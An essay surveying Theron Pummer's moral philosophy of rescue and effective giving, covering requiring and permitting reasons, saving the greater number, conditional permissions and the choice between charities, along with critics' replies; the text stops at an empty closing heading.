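# Theron Pummer on the duty to rescue, effective giving and the moral basis of effective altruism

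## When you must save a stranger, and when you need not

Theron Pummer is a moral philosopher who works on what people owe to strangers in danger. He received his doctorate from the University of California San Diego in 2013, held a research fellowship at Oxford in 2014 and 2015, and has taught at St Andrews since 2015, according to his profile at The Conversation. He is now Professor and Director of Research there, according to the university's *Prof Theron Pummer* page. His main book is *The Rules of Rescue* (2023). He also edited a volume on effective altruism with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and in 2023 he had another book, *Hypersensitive Ethics*, under contract.

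Effective altruism is both a social movement and an idea, and Pummer writes mostly about the idea. The encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer, 2020) defines it as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it without violating any side-constraints. Side-constraints are limits on what you may do to people along the way, such as bans on harming, lying and stealing. The entry opens with the problems of climate change, extreme poverty, nuclear weapons, factory farming, and the risks of new technologies such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Its definition leaves open whether anyone has a duty to join the project.

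Greaves and Pummer's *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* (2019) was the first collective study of the thinking behind the movement. It has fifteen essays and a foreword by Peter Singer, whose 1972 article on famine led Pummer to start giving to charity. The contributors include William MacAskill on how to define effective altruism, Toby Ord on cost-effectiveness in global health, and Amanda Askell on whether to prefer interventions backed by more evidence to equally promising ones backed by less.

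The quickest argument for a duty to be an effective altruist starts from act consequentialism, the view that you must always do whichever available act has the best outcome. If that is true, giving to a less useful charity is wrong, and so is spending the money on yourself when it would do more good elsewhere. Pummer rejects this view. In a 2023 interview for the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he described himself as a non-consequentialist who thinks that outcomes matter morally, but so do constraints against harming people and permissions to live your own life. He leans towards the pluralism of W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties (to help, to keep promises, not to harm) and must weigh them against each other. But he wrote the book so that contractualists and virtue ethicists could accept it too.

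In the book, Pummer describes effective altruism as using time, money and other resources to help others the most, and leaves out the phrase "the most good". Hayden Wilkinson, reviewing it in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, thinks this sets the book apart. Defenders of a duty to give effectively have often appealed to the impersonal good, the idea that one outcome is better than another from no particular person's point of view. Pummer starts instead from the person who will die if you do nothing.

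### Two rescues and a test

In Costless Rescue, a boulder is about to crush a stranger to death, and you can stop it without any sacrifice. Costly Rescue is the same, except that you will lose your legs if you save the stranger. Pummer gives the verdicts most people would. You must save the stranger in Costless Rescue. In Costly Rescue you may save the stranger, and it would be admirable, but you may also decline.

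These verdicts are hard to explain by weighing moral reasons alone. Suppose that your interest in keeping your legs were an ordinary moral reason, to be weighed against the stranger's life. If it were stronger, a hero who gave up their legs would be acting wrongly. If it were weaker, you would have to give up your legs. If the two were exactly equal, you could do either, but then any small addition to the stranger's side would require the sacrifice, and it doesn't seem that you would have to lose your legs because the stranger also stood to lose a hat.

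So Pummer works with two kinds of reason, adapting a distinction that Joshua Gert drew in 2003 for rational choice. A requiring reason counts towards an act being morally required. A permitting reason can make an act permissible without counting towards its being required. It works by blocking: it stops the balance of requiring reasons from making an act wrong. To find out whether an act is permissible, you go through these steps:

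1. Compare the act with each alternative, one at a time.
2. Ask whether there is more requiring reason to do the alternative. If this is not so for any alternative, the act is permissible.
3. Where there is more requiring reason to do the alternative, ask whether a permitting reason in favour of the original act is strong enough to defeat the difference. If it fails to do so even once, the act is wrong.

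In Costless Rescue, doing nothing is wrong because you have far more requiring reason to save the stranger and no permitting reason to do nothing. In Costly Rescue, the requiring reason is just as strong, but the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason strong enough to make doing nothing permissible. Saving the stranger is also permissible, because there is no alternative that you have more requiring reason to do.

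Harm to other people gives you a requiring reason against a rescue. If the only way to save the stranger is to crush an unwilling bystander's legs, that reason is strong, and Pummer counts the rescue as wrong. If the rescue would merely bruise the bystander's arm, the reason to save a life is much stronger, and you must go ahead if no other reasons apply.

Permitting reasons can come from the sacrifice a rescue would require of you or from your autonomy. Pummer adds what he calls individualist permitting reasons, which come from the stake of the particular person you would save and matter when you have to choose between people. But a mere preference not to help isn't a permitting reason. If that is your only reason not to press a button that would stop the boulder, you must press it.

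Daniel Muñoz, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who has also written with Pummer, thinks this account of permitting reasons is essentially right but leaves something unexplained. In Costly Rescue, the sacrifice you would have to make removes the requirement to save the stranger, even though saving them is still the better thing to do. Pummer's account doesn't include a reason for this, but it is compatible with quite different ones.

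### How large a cost you must bear

You must save a stranger if doing so would only muddy your shoes, but you need not if you would lose your legs doing so. Pummer considers two ways of drawing a line between such extremes.

One view uses a multiplier, M. You must accept a harm whenever doing so spares a stranger a harm at least M times as large. Suppose you can spare a stranger 100 headaches. You may surely decline if you would have to suffer 99 headaches yourself, but surely not if you would have to suffer only one. A multiplier of 10 gives both answers, as would many other numbers. But a fixed multiplier sets no upper limit on what you must bear, which is a problem when the harms are very large. With M at 10, you would have to accept five years of pain to spare a stranger fifty.

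The other way is to set an absolute limit on how much you can be required to sacrifice in a rescue, however much the stranger stands to lose. You would then not have to bear the five years. On its own, though, this limit would still allow requirements below it that are too demanding. If it were a year of pain, you would have to suffer 360 days to spare a stranger 370, for a net saving of only ten days.

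You could combine the two, and then neither result follows. But the cases don't settle what the numbers should be, and it may well be vague where the line falls. (Costs that add up over many rescues are a further complication.)

Pummer likens permitting reasons to a breakwater that holds back a tide of requiring reasons. The philosopher Violetta Igneski points out that this image gives little guidance until we know how high the breakwater has to be. She also has a reservation about Pummer's method. Pummer begins from verdicts about imagined cases and then looks for the best explanation of them, so someone who doesn't share the verdicts has little reason to accept the explanation. But she is more worried about readers who do share them and want to know what justifies the moderate position they already hold.

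Pummer defends his stylized cases as something like controlled experiments. Real decisions about helping people differ from one another in many ways at once, but Costless Rescue and Costly Rescue differ only in what happens to your legs. If the verdict changes between them, the cost must be the reason.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that the cases are artificial, since their artificiality isolates the factor. It answers Igneski less well. A controlled comparison can show that the rescuer's sacrifice makes a difference without showing why, or how much sacrifice is enough. It also relies on the reader's own judgement, which can't be checked the way a laboratory instrument can.

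### When helping would also be better for you

In the cases so far, people were permitted not to help when helping would leave them worse off. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* (2025), Pummer argues that this permission can remain even without such a loss. His main example is Career Choice. You can spend decades working in medicine or as a musician, and you would enjoy both equally. As a doctor you would save many lives, and you would be better off overall because medicine pays much better. As a musician you would save no lives. Pummer thinks you may still choose music.

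If the only permitting reasons were reasons to avoid ending up worse off, you would have to go into medicine in Career Choice, because doing so would not leave you worse off overall. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion. Joe Horton, for example, has defended the principle that you ought to spare someone significant harm whenever you can do so at no cost to yourself or others and without violating a constraint. Pummer takes "no cost" to mean no net cost, and he thinks Career Choice is a counterexample to the principle on that reading.

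He then looks at other explanations, mostly by altering the cases until the proposed factor is gone:

- Perhaps you can't be sure that the rewards will arrive. But the case says that you are certain of them.
- Perhaps helping would be psychologically difficult. Then imagine that you have accidentally swallowed a drug that makes it easy.
- Perhaps the work involves burdens that are bad in themselves, even if the pay makes up for them. Then shrink the burdens until they hardly matter.
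- Perhaps medicine would get in the way of your personal projects. Then suppose that you have no project it would impede.

It still seems to Pummer that you may choose music in each version. A mere preference for music doesn't explain why either, given what he says about the person who would prefer not to press the button.

One could instead deny that you had any requiring reason to become a doctor. Pummer responds by asking you to imagine a life with only one opportunity to help anyone, in which you can save a distant stranger for one dollar. You would have to pay. If the only opportunity were instead the one in Career Choice, it is hard to see how the reason to save lives could no longer exist, yet choosing music still seems permissible.

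His own explanation is that you have autonomy-based permitting reasons, which he describes in his Feature Choice View. At least where no one else's rights are in play, you have a permitting reason to choose between alternatives if and only if they differ in their valuable features. Music offers artistic creativity, for instance, and medicine offers wealth. The permitting reason is stronger the more the alternatives differ in these features and the more you care about the features of the one you choose. A large difference can give you a strong permitting reason even if you care only a little, but no amount of caring can make up for a tiny difference.

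The view doesn't excuse people who won't muddy their shoes to save a life, because clean shoes have little value for even a strong fondness to magnify. Pummer tests the same point on bigger choices. In one case, you choose between two careers that are identical except that you would wear red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted glasses in the other, and only the green career saves lives. You don't care which glasses you wear, so you must take the green career, even though decades of your time are at stake. Similarly, you would have to sacrifice your arms to save a stranger if it were painless and exactly similar arms grew back at once. Pummer thinks you could refuse if you got superior robotic arms instead.

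It also matters whose plans the rescue would disrupt. Suppose you are driving to an interview for a career in music, and you can save a life by donating a dollar only if you slow down and miss the interview. You would then go into medicine, which would be better for you. Pummer thinks you may drive on. If you are instead driving a bus, and a passenger you barely know would miss the interview, he thinks you must slow down and donate. A mild preference can support a strong permission not to save someone if it is about how your own life goes, but not if it is about how a stranger's life goes.

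The Feature Choice View fits these verdicts well, but Pummer built it to fit them, and he declines to say how we should measure differences between values. Career Choice is also a less secure starting point than Costly Rescue, because its alternatives differ in many ways at once and a reader who pictures the patients may doubt that a taste for music is enough. Muñoz discussed a similar career case in the book and found the idea promising but the case less clean than Pummer's others.

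Muñoz proposes instead to ground permissions in rights, without appealing to cost. On this view, you may keep your legs in Costly Rescue because they are yours. If you could save your own life only by taking an unwilling person's kidney, taking it would certainly change how your life unfolds, so why doesn't autonomy give you a permitting reason to do so? Pummer answers in the book that autonomy-based permitting reasons don't extend to acts that contravene other people's rights. Muñoz finds this plausible but unexplained. If permissions came from rights, they would cover only what you own, and this limit would need no further explanation.

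Their views also differ on things that nobody owns. Suppose a shark is chasing you and another swimmer towards an unowned canoe with room for one, and whoever is left in the water will lose a leg. As Muñoz reads him, Pummer has to say that you may take the canoe if you get there first, even if the other swimmer needs it more. If permissions come only from rights, you have no special claim to the canoe, and Muñoz is drawn to Helen Frowe's view that ideally you should toss a coin.

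In the 2025 paper, Pummer leaves open whether autonomy is grounded in rights, but his own cases are a problem for a theory that relies on rights alone. You own your arms whether robotic arms or perfect copies will replace them, yet the verdict differs between the two cases. Muñoz could reply that a right over your body gives you a permission only when something of value to you is at stake. That may be correct, but it reintroduces something much like cost, or Pummer's valuable features.

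### Whether requiring reasons need a deeper theory

Muñoz and Igneski ask Pummer to say more about permissions, while Thomas Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024), challenges his use of requiring reasons. Pummer hopes to draw substantial conclusions about helping strangers from cases like Singer's shallow pond, where a child is drowning and you need only wade in, without committing himself to any controversial theory. Sinclair doubts that this is possible, because the argument depends on when requiring reasons are present, and he thinks we can't know that until we know what they are.

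Sinclair's own suggestion begins with blame. If you watch the child drown to keep your trousers clean, people will resent you for treating the child as mattering less than the minimum that anyone has to matter to you. Sinclair calls this "recognition failure". For him, a requiring reason is one that creates a presumption of recognition failure if you ignore it, and a permitting reason is one that can overturn that presumption. This helps explain why no amount of minor pleasure could justify killing someone, and why you wrong nobody by failing to give a treat to a person who is already doing fine.

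But the presumption depends on how far you have engaged with the other person's plight. Sinclair imagines George, in New York, who dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, in Massachusetts. While they are talking, an aneurysm ruptures and Roman starts to lose consciousness. George must call an ambulance, even though Roman is a distant stranger he can't see. In another case, a cyclist who rides past a school every day has warned the authorities for years that a child will get out through the faulty gate and fall in the river. One morning this happens a few yards away, and the cyclist doesn't notice. Sinclair thinks the cyclist had no requiring reason to save that child, rather than having such a reason and also an excuse. He thinks people who know about global poverty in a general way, and don't donate, are usually more like the cyclist than like George.

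The obvious reply is that failing to engage can itself be wrong, as when a parent doesn't bother to check on a small child in the bath. Sinclair agrees about the parent, but we expect parents to look out for their own children. Extending that expectation to strangers everywhere would require a theory of what we are responsible for noticing.

The comparison with the cyclist looks strained in at least one respect. The cyclist doesn't know, at the moment it matters, that there is anything to be done, but someone deciding whether to donate may know that a payment now would probably save somebody, and lack only the person's name. Sinclair's account leaves unclear whether that is enough engagement. Still, his main claim doesn't depend on the cyclist. To say that need and the ability to meet it are always enough for a requiring reason is to take a side on what requiring reasons are, and the pond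 case can't settle which side is right. Pummer edited the journal issue that carried the article, and in a question-and-answer piece for the University of Illinois Press he called the challenge "worth taking seriously". He still holds that you have a requiring reason to help a distant stranger in need whenever you can.

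## Saving fewer people when you could save more

If you have a requiring reason to help every stranger you can, you will often have more such reasons than you can act on. In Pummer's case Costless Conflict, three strangers, A, B and C, face a deadly threat. You can save either A or both B and C, but not all three. Neither rescue requires any sacrifice from you. Pummer holds that you must save B and C.

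John Taurek rejected this in 1977, arguing that the numbers don't count in such a choice because none of the three stands to lose more than one life. Some who share his doubts would let you toss a coin. On Pummer's account, it is wrong to save only A because the requiring reasons to save B and to save C together outweigh the requiring reason to save A, and you have no permitting reason to save A that is strong enough to make up the difference.

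Pummer rejects a quicker argument for the same verdict. The argument is that saving B and C is better than saving B alone, and saving B alone is morally equivalent to saving A, so saving B and C must be better than saving A. He denies the equivalence because he thinks your reasons to save a number of people consist of reasons to save particular people, and A and B are different people.

### A life, or a life and a finger

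Suppose you can save either A's life, or B's life and C's finger. Pummer thinks you may save A. But if reasons to save different people combine, then small reasons should combine with large ones. There would then be slightly more requiring reason to choose the second option, so it seems you would have to leave A to die.

A's stake in living gives you both a requiring reason and an individualist permitting reason to save A. Let r be the strength of the requiring reason to save a life, f the strength of the requiring reason to save a finger, and p the strength of the permitting reason. In the finger case, the requiring reasons to save the two lives balance, leaving a difference of only f against saving A, so you may save A if p is greater than f. In Costless Conflict the difference is a whole life, r, so saving A is wrong if p is less than r. Both verdicts hold as long as p is between f and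 r.

Wilkinson gives a larger example, in which you can save 100 people, or save 100 others and also spare one more person a hangnail. The permitting reasons let you save the first 100. But it isn't obvious whether permitting reasons add up as requiring reasons do. Suppose you can save 100 people or 101 others. If permitting reasons add up, you have 100p in favour of saving the 100, and the difference against it is still only r. You would be free to save the smaller group even if p were just a fiftieth of r. Some people may welcome that freedom, but it weakens the claim that numbers count. If permitting reasons don't add up, we need to know why not.

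A different problem is that if mild pains add up without limit, sparing enough people a mild pain must outweigh sparing one person agony. Pummer recommends limited aggregation to readers who can't accept this. On this view, you add up harms only when they are close enough in size to the harm they compete with. Even billions of mild pains don't count against agony, because each is too small by comparison. Mild pains still count against each other, so you should spare a billion people a mild pain rather than a thousand others the same pain.

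One well-known difficulty with this view is that any line between harms that are close enough and harms that aren't may look arbitrary. Another is that the view can rank options in a circle. In 2018 the philosopher Joe Horton raised a further problem, which arises when we merge two choices into one. Suppose that losing a leg is close enough to death to count against it, and that losing a finger is close enough to losing a leg, but not to death. You should then save one life rather than a million fingers. Suppose that you should also save a thousand legs rather than one life. If we merge these choices, the winners (a life and a thousand legs) are on one side and the losers (a million fingers and a life) are on the other. If the two lives cancel out, a thousand legs remain against a million fingers, and the side with the fingers may well win, even though both groups on that side lost when the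 choices were separate.

*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025) accepts that limited aggregation can't avoid reversals of this kind, but argues that they aren't devastating. That seems right about this example, at least, because adding a life to each side changes what the fingers are weighed against.

Pummer also has to reconcile limited aggregation with individualist permitting reasons. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a critical commentary on the book, argues that this will take more work than he suggests, and that he has not yet done enough to show that individualist permitting reasons are plausible. The finger case gives some idea of the difficulty. If a finger is too small a loss to count against a life, limited aggregation already explains why you may save A, so the permitting reason is not needed. The permitting reason would matter only if C stood to lose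 something large enough to count against a death, such as a leg, but then it is less clear that you may save A.

More generally, Muñoz complains that although Pummer responds to several objections to the view that numbers count, the book contains no new argument that would persuade someone who denies it. Pummer does point out that, even if you may save your own life in a way that harms one person, few people think you may do so in a way that harms many. Muñoz finds this point interesting but familiar. Since Pummer takes helping effectively to mean helping more people, Muñoz wants either a stronger case for counting numbers or an argument that sceptics should give effectively too.

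### Saving one when you could save both

In Pummer's Costly No-Conflict case, two strangers are about to die. You can save one or both of them, but you will lose your legs either way. You can also do nothing. People who deny that numbers count in Costless Conflict can still accept Pummer's verdicts on this case, because saving both strangers doesn't require letting anyone else die.

As in Costly Rescue, you may do nothing. But it seems wrong to save only one person. You have much more requiring reason to save both, and losing your legs gives you no permitting reason to save fewer, because you lose them whether you save one or both. The interests of the person you would save don't give you one either, because that person survives in both rescues. Pummer rejects the objection that you may save only one because your body is yours to use as you like. He replies that the two rescues use your body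 in the same way, and that such a permission would in any case be too weak to justify leaving someone to die.

Horton showed in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) that these two verdicts are hard to combine. In his version you would lose your arms, and the people in danger are two children. The puzzle runs as follows:

1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
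4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Suppose someone who dislikes one of the children is willing to give up their arms to save the other, but is not going to save both. The conclusion seems to imply that this person should let both children die. Horton thinks the best moral view would surely not discourage them from saving the one.

Horton's own solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are unwilling to give up your arms, you may save neither child. If you are willing to give them up to save one child, you can't appeal to their loss as a reason not to save both, so you must save both. If you won't save both, you should save one as the next best thing.

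Pummer sees two difficulties with this, though he doesn't think either is decisive. The first is that anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view they were never free to refuse, and nobody who makes a sacrifice has gone beyond the call of duty. The second is that you can be willing to do something and still not do it. Suppose you are willing to lose your arms to save the children, but also willing to let them die to keep your arms, and you keep your arms. Another person in the same position never considers the sacrifice. On Horton's view you acted wrongly and the other person didn't, so the view seems to require less of people because they are selfish.

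In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer keeps both verdicts and rejects the principle in step 3, at least when we read it as advice to someone who has ruled out the best option. Sometimes that advice is good. You may say something nice or say nothing, but it is wrong to say something nasty, so if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing. But in a case he calls Hot Death, you can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another button that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. You may surely do nothing, and it seems wrong to press the first button when the second would save the foot as well. The principle then implies, absurdly in Pummer's view, that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let a hundred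 children die.

The two examples differ because saying something nasty is worse than saying nothing, whereas saving a hundred children is much better than saving none. The only objection to pressing the first button is that you could have done better with no extra sacrifice, and that objection no longer applies once we set the better option aside. So Pummer says you have a conditional permission to save one child, given that you are not going to save both. You may also save neither, because saving one would still mean losing your arms. If the rescue required no sacrifice, someone who wasn't going to save both would have to save one.

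Muñoz and Pummer return to conditional claims in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* (2022), where they treat a condition as narrowing the options you compare. This fits well with the test for permissibility in terms of requiring and permitting reasons. If you remove saving both from the options and apply the test again, saving one and saving neither are each permissible.

This solution removes the bad advice to save neither child if you won't save both. It still doesn't let you make saving only one permissible by deciding not to save both, just as a murderer can't make murder permissible by deciding to do it gently. But whether it removes the puzzle depends on how we understand the word "if". Pummer accepts that you ought to save both children or neither. On one reading, "if you don't save both, you ought to save neither" means the same thing, so he couldn't reject it. He needs a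 reading on which "if you don't save both" sets that option aside and "ought" applies only to the remaining options. That reading seems natural enough, since it is how we understand advice to people who are going to do wrong anyway.

It also seems strange to rank saving one person below saving nobody, and conditional permissions do little to address this worry. Jeff McMahan asks how the only person who did any good could be the only person who did wrong, when they were free to do no good at all. Pummer replied to McMahan in 2016 that whether an act is wrong can depend on what else you could have done. The person who saves one has refused to do something much better without any extra sacrifice, and the person who does nothing hasn't. Pummer also thinks that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one. Readers who can't believe that will still find the ranking strange, even if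 they accept the conditional permission.

### Choosing between charities

In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Pummer argues against the assumption that if you may keep some money for yourself, you may also give it to any harmless charity you like. He thinks this is often false. He had raised the assumption with at least three hundred people, and he estimates that about half found it plausible.

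The article grew out of a blog post in which Pummer imagined one person drowning in West Lake and a hundred in East Lake. You are 50 miles to the south, and getting there would cost you $200. He supposes that you may stay where you are, but if you go, you must launch your boat into East Lake. Donors don't usually pay first and choose a charity later, so he then puts you halfway between lakes 100 miles apart. You can spend $200 to go west and save one person, or $200 to go east and save a hundred. Going west still seems wrong.

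The article makes the same point with runaway trains and the loss of an arm, and supports it with a principle he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness: it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative if the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and everything else is equal. In the book, the donor has $6,000 and is permitted to keep it. One charity would save one life with the money and another would save two. If giving to either would require the same sacrifice from the donor, it is wrong to give to the first.

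This resembles Costly No-Conflict, but the charities would presumably save different people, so choosing the better one means leaving someone else unsaved. The argument about giving therefore depends on the claim that numbers count, and Muñoz's complaint applies to it. The article allows readers who doubt that we must save the greater number to replace the lives with smaller and larger amounts of good. That may help with some sceptics, but not with those who object to adding up benefits to different people.

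The principle also doesn't cover donors for whom giving to the better charity would be a greater sacrifice, and Pummer counts losses to your projects and personal concerns as sacrifices. If you care deeply about fighting blindness, you may be free to give to a charity for blind people even though giving to another cause would do slightly more good. McMahan describes a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people, and suggests that she would have no duty to help people because it would be a greater sacrifice for her. Pummer answers with another version of the train case, in which you must lose your arm to save one person, or lose your arm and have a mild sore throat to save a hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one. So a slight preference for dogs wouldn't exempt the philanthropist unless she was very badly off or had already sacrificed a great deal. A strong attachment might,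 but it may justify giving only part of the money to her favourite cause, since donations can usually be split.

One worry is that people who hear this argument will stop giving, since keeping the money is a cheaper way to avoid doing wrong. Pummer doubts that they will. He adds that even if many did, a small number who moved to much better charities could more than make up for it. In any case, bad effects wouldn't make the view false. He leaves open whether it is permissible to stop giving merely to avoid giving badly. The conditional permission from 2019 makes the worry less pressing, because it allows donors who refuse to support the better charity to give to the other one, and so gives them no reason to keep their money instead.

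Johann Frick wrote a critical précis of Pummer's 2016 article for a discussion on the blog PEA Soup in April 2017, and Sinclair responded to the article in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to Be Effective Altruists?* (2018). Wilkinson places Sinclair's paper among those that resist a duty to give effectively by denying that the impersonal good matters much to what we ought to do. Pummer's article seems open to this objection because it calls acts better or worse according to the impartial value of their outcomes, though Pummer suggests in a footnote that some other notion could serve the same purpose.

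The book supplies one, since its argument starts from requiring reasons to save particular people rather than from the impersonal good. But the argument now relies more heavily on the claim that reasons to save different people combine. It also relies on the claim that we have requiring reasons to help distant strangers at all, which Sinclair questioned in his 2024 article.

### How a wrong act can deserve praise

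In *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy* (2021), Pummer argues that a wrong act without any excuse can be praiseworthy overall, and can even deserve more praise than a permissible alternative. It may still sound harsh to say that someone who gives $6,000 to save a life has acted wrongly when someone who keeps the money has not, but on his view this judgement needn't settle whom we should praise.

He begins with cases in which an act is praiseworthy in one respect and blameworthy in another. In Flight, you can save one of two dying strangers by missing an expensive international flight, or both by also muddying your clothes. If you save only one, you deserve some credit for giving up the flight, but more discredit for letting the other stranger die to keep your clothes clean. In Hand, a hundred strangers are about to die and another is about to lose a finger. You can save the hundred lives by losing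 your hand, or save the finger too by also stubbing your toe. It is wrong not to save the finger, but the credit for giving up your hand to save a hundred people seems much greater than the discredit.

Hand doesn't quite show that a wrong act can deserve more praise than a permissible one, because Pummer thinks it would also be wrong to do nothing there. To show how this could happen, he describes how praise and blame depend on reasons. You deserve more praise for an act the stronger the requiring reasons for it are, and the stronger your justification for not doing it was. You deserve no blame if you do what you have most requiring reason to do, or if you have a sufficient justification for doing something else. Otherwise, blame grows with how far your act falls short of the best-supported one and with how far your justification falls short of being sufficient. Pummer suggests that we could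 multiply these two shortfalls.

In Costly No-Conflict, someone who saves no one deserves neither blame nor praise, because the loss of their legs is a sufficient justification for not helping. Someone who saves one stranger deserves praise for giving up their legs, and blame for leaving the other to die when saving both would have required no greater sacrifice. If the praise is greater than the blame, this person deserves more praise overall than someone who saves no one, even though saving no one isn't wrong.

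It may not be greater in this case, since a stranger has died for no reason. Pummer says his claim doesn't depend on any particular case. Hot Death, from his earlier article, seems a better example. In that case, you may do nothing, and it is wrong to save the hundred children without also saving the foot. But it is hard to believe that someone who died in agony to save a hundred children deserves less praise than someone who did nothing.

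In Hot Death, this person pressed a single button, and pressing it was wrong because the other button was available. This counts against the objection that they did two things, saving the hundred and failing to save the foot, and that only the first deserves praise and only the second was wrong.

The person's motives are a more serious problem. It is hard to see why anyone ready to die for a hundred children would let another child lose a foot for nothing. If they confused the buttons, they have an excuse, and Pummer's claim is about acts without an excuse. If they wanted the child to suffer, they deserve much more blame. A suitable motive is easier to imagine in the case of charity. A donor might give $6,000 to the organisation that happened to ask first, knowing that another would save two people with the same money.

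## Saving a drowning stranger and donating to charity

Pummer asks whether people who can give to charity are required to, as well as how donors should choose between charities. In his case Pond, a stranger is drowning near you and you can save them at some personal sacrifice. In Charity, the strangers are far away, and every $3,000 you donate saves a life. In Pond v. Charity, you can either save the one drowning stranger or donate $6,000 to save two distant strangers, but you can't do both.

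Most people think you must help in Pond, but far fewer think you must give in Charity. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything nearly as morally significant, it is wrong not to. Giving to effective charities can prevent very bad things without such a sacrifice, so he concluded that it is wrong not to give.

Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, admires how little this argument assumes. Singer is a consequentialist, but he deliberately leaves open what counts as "nearly as morally significant". Someone who thinks you may keep both your kidneys, or that you mustn't steal from the rich to give to charity, can accept the premise by counting the loss of a kidney or the theft as significant enough. The argument then doesn't imply that you must give until you are poor yourself. But it still needs Charity to resemble Pond in the ways that matter.

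### Five differences

Pummer looks at five differences that might explain why you must help in Pond but not in Charity, and thinks none of them does. You can easily test them by holding everything else fixed, including how much you would sacrifice by helping.

The obvious difference is distance. Suppose you could save someone on another continent by pressing a button, but doing so would ruin your clothes, just as wading into the pond would. The distance doesn't seem to excuse you from helping. It matters in ordinary life because people far away are usually harder to see and reach.

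A second difference is salience, or how vivid another person's need is to you. The stranger in the pond can look you in the eye. But suppose you learn about the drowning from a text message that you know to be true. Ignoring the message may be less cold than walking past the pond, but that is more relevant to your character than to whether you must help. In a 2022 interview on the radio programme *Philosophy Talk*, Pummer said that sympathy usually starts with people we can see, and suggested that it would be arbitrary to limit it to them.

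You may also be the only person who can save the stranger in the pond, whereas millions of people could donate. But if twenty others are standing on the bank and none of them will help, the stranger will still drown unless you act. If one of them were about to jump in, you could stay out of the water, but only because the stranger would no longer need your help.

Pummer thinks it makes no great difference whether people in need are victims of injustice or of bad luck. Some people think poverty differs from the drowning case because it results from injustice, so those who caused it should put it right. But if someone had pushed the stranger into the pond, you would still have to pull them out, even though the culprit was to blame.

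The last difference is that donors can't know whom they will help. If the water were too dark for you to see who was drowning, that wouldn't remove your duty to rescue them either. This difference is the hardest for Pummer to deal with, because a charity may spread its help so widely that no particular person gains much chance of being helped.

The philosopher Fiona Woollard has defended some of these differences. She holds that you must make substantial sacrifices for people in an emergency if you are personally involved in it, but not otherwise. You can be involved by being physically close to the victims, being the only one who can help, or having a personal encounter with them. Pummer and the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp replied in *Rescue and Personal Involvement* (2020) that none of the three matters in this way.

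Woollard could say that testing the factors separately misses their combined effect. Perhaps distance alone excuses nobody, but distance, invisibility and a crowd of other possible helpers together do. We can check this by changing all the factors at once. Suppose the stranger is round the corner and out of sight, a criminal threw them into the water, twenty idle people are nearby, and you have no way to learn who the stranger is. It still seems that you must help if you know you can. This is fairly good evidence against Woollard, though a reader who imagines the case vividly may be imagining an encounter with the stranger, which the case leaves out.

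### Rescue after rescue

There is another difference, which Pummer does think matters. People rarely come across drowning strangers, but they can donate every day of their lives.

In Pummer's case Frequent NearPlus, nearby rescues are just as frequent. Pummer holds that your reason to save each stranger stays as strong as your reason to save the first. The hundredth stranger has as much to lose, and your having saved the other ninety-nine doesn't help them. But your permitting reasons grow, because Pummer counts the expected cost over a lifetime and the loss of control over how your life goes. Suppose a rescue costs $3,000. You might well have to pay if this happened only once. But if a rescue came up every month for forty years and you always paid, you would save 480 people, spend $1.44 million, and have to arrange your life around the next call. The lifetime cost and the loss of control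 can together make it permissible to stop, even though the next rescue would cost no more than the first.

The fact that your sacrifices add up doesn't by itself explain why you may stop rescuing people, because the lives you save add up too. If you could only multiply the weight of your own losses by a fixed amount, you could never stop, since the ratio of your losses to theirs is the same after 480 rescues as after one. Permission to stop seems to require something like an absolute limit on sacrifice over a whole life.

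Pummer also counts it as a burden to be permanently "switched on", looking out for people to help and working out how to help them. Wilkinson thinks Pummer is too quick to claim that this burden gives us strong permitting reasons to switch off.

If distance and salience don't matter but numbers do, then in Pond v. Charity you should apparently let the stranger drown and send the money abroad. Philosophers call this the callousness objection. In the *Philosophy Talk* interview, Pummer answered it with the example of someone who has already helped so much that they may take a break from giving. During the break they come across a drowning child. To donate instead, they would have to turn their attention back to giving, whereas the child already has their attention. Saving the child can therefore be a smaller sacrifice for them, and this can make it permissible to save one person rather than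 two.

That seems plausible for someone who has earned a break, as long as the sacrifice is going back on permanent call. Thinking about charity for a moment is too small a burden to weigh against a life. The answer also leaves out people who have never given anything. They have no break to protect, so unless donating would be a greater sacrifice for them in some other way, Pummer's view seems to imply that they should leave the child in the water and save the two by donating. Many readers will find this harder to believe than anything he says about distance.

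### Friends, family and projects

Pummer thinks you may save someone you love rather than several strangers, at least if there aren't too many strangers. He said in the interview that you might even be required to save a family member. Special connections also affect how much you must do for strangers over a lifetime, and here he distinguishes connections you are responsible for acquiring, such as friendships and memberships, from those you aren't, such as being somebody's child.

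Suppose that, without any special connections, you would be morally required to spend $100,000 on strangers over your life. Then a friend needs $10,000. Because you took on the friendship responsibly, the total you can be required to spend may rise to $110,000, and you still owe strangers as much as before. If your mother needs the money instead, the total doesn't rise, so you may give strangers $10,000 less. In a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Muñoz says that a parent's medical bills can justify giving less to charity, but commitments to a pickleball club can't.

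The reason for this is presumably that you shouldn't be able to reduce what you owe strangers by taking on other commitments. That seems fair for the pickleball club. It is less clear for friendships, which tend to grow out of sharing a class or an office, and few people think about the sacrifices involved when they become friends.

Personal attachments can also justify supporting a less effective charity, as they did for the donor who cared deeply about blindness. Pummer said in the interview that a whim isn't enough. When asked about the arts, he counted them as personal spending, which people who aren't utilitarians can allow themselves.

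### One identified person or two out of ten billion

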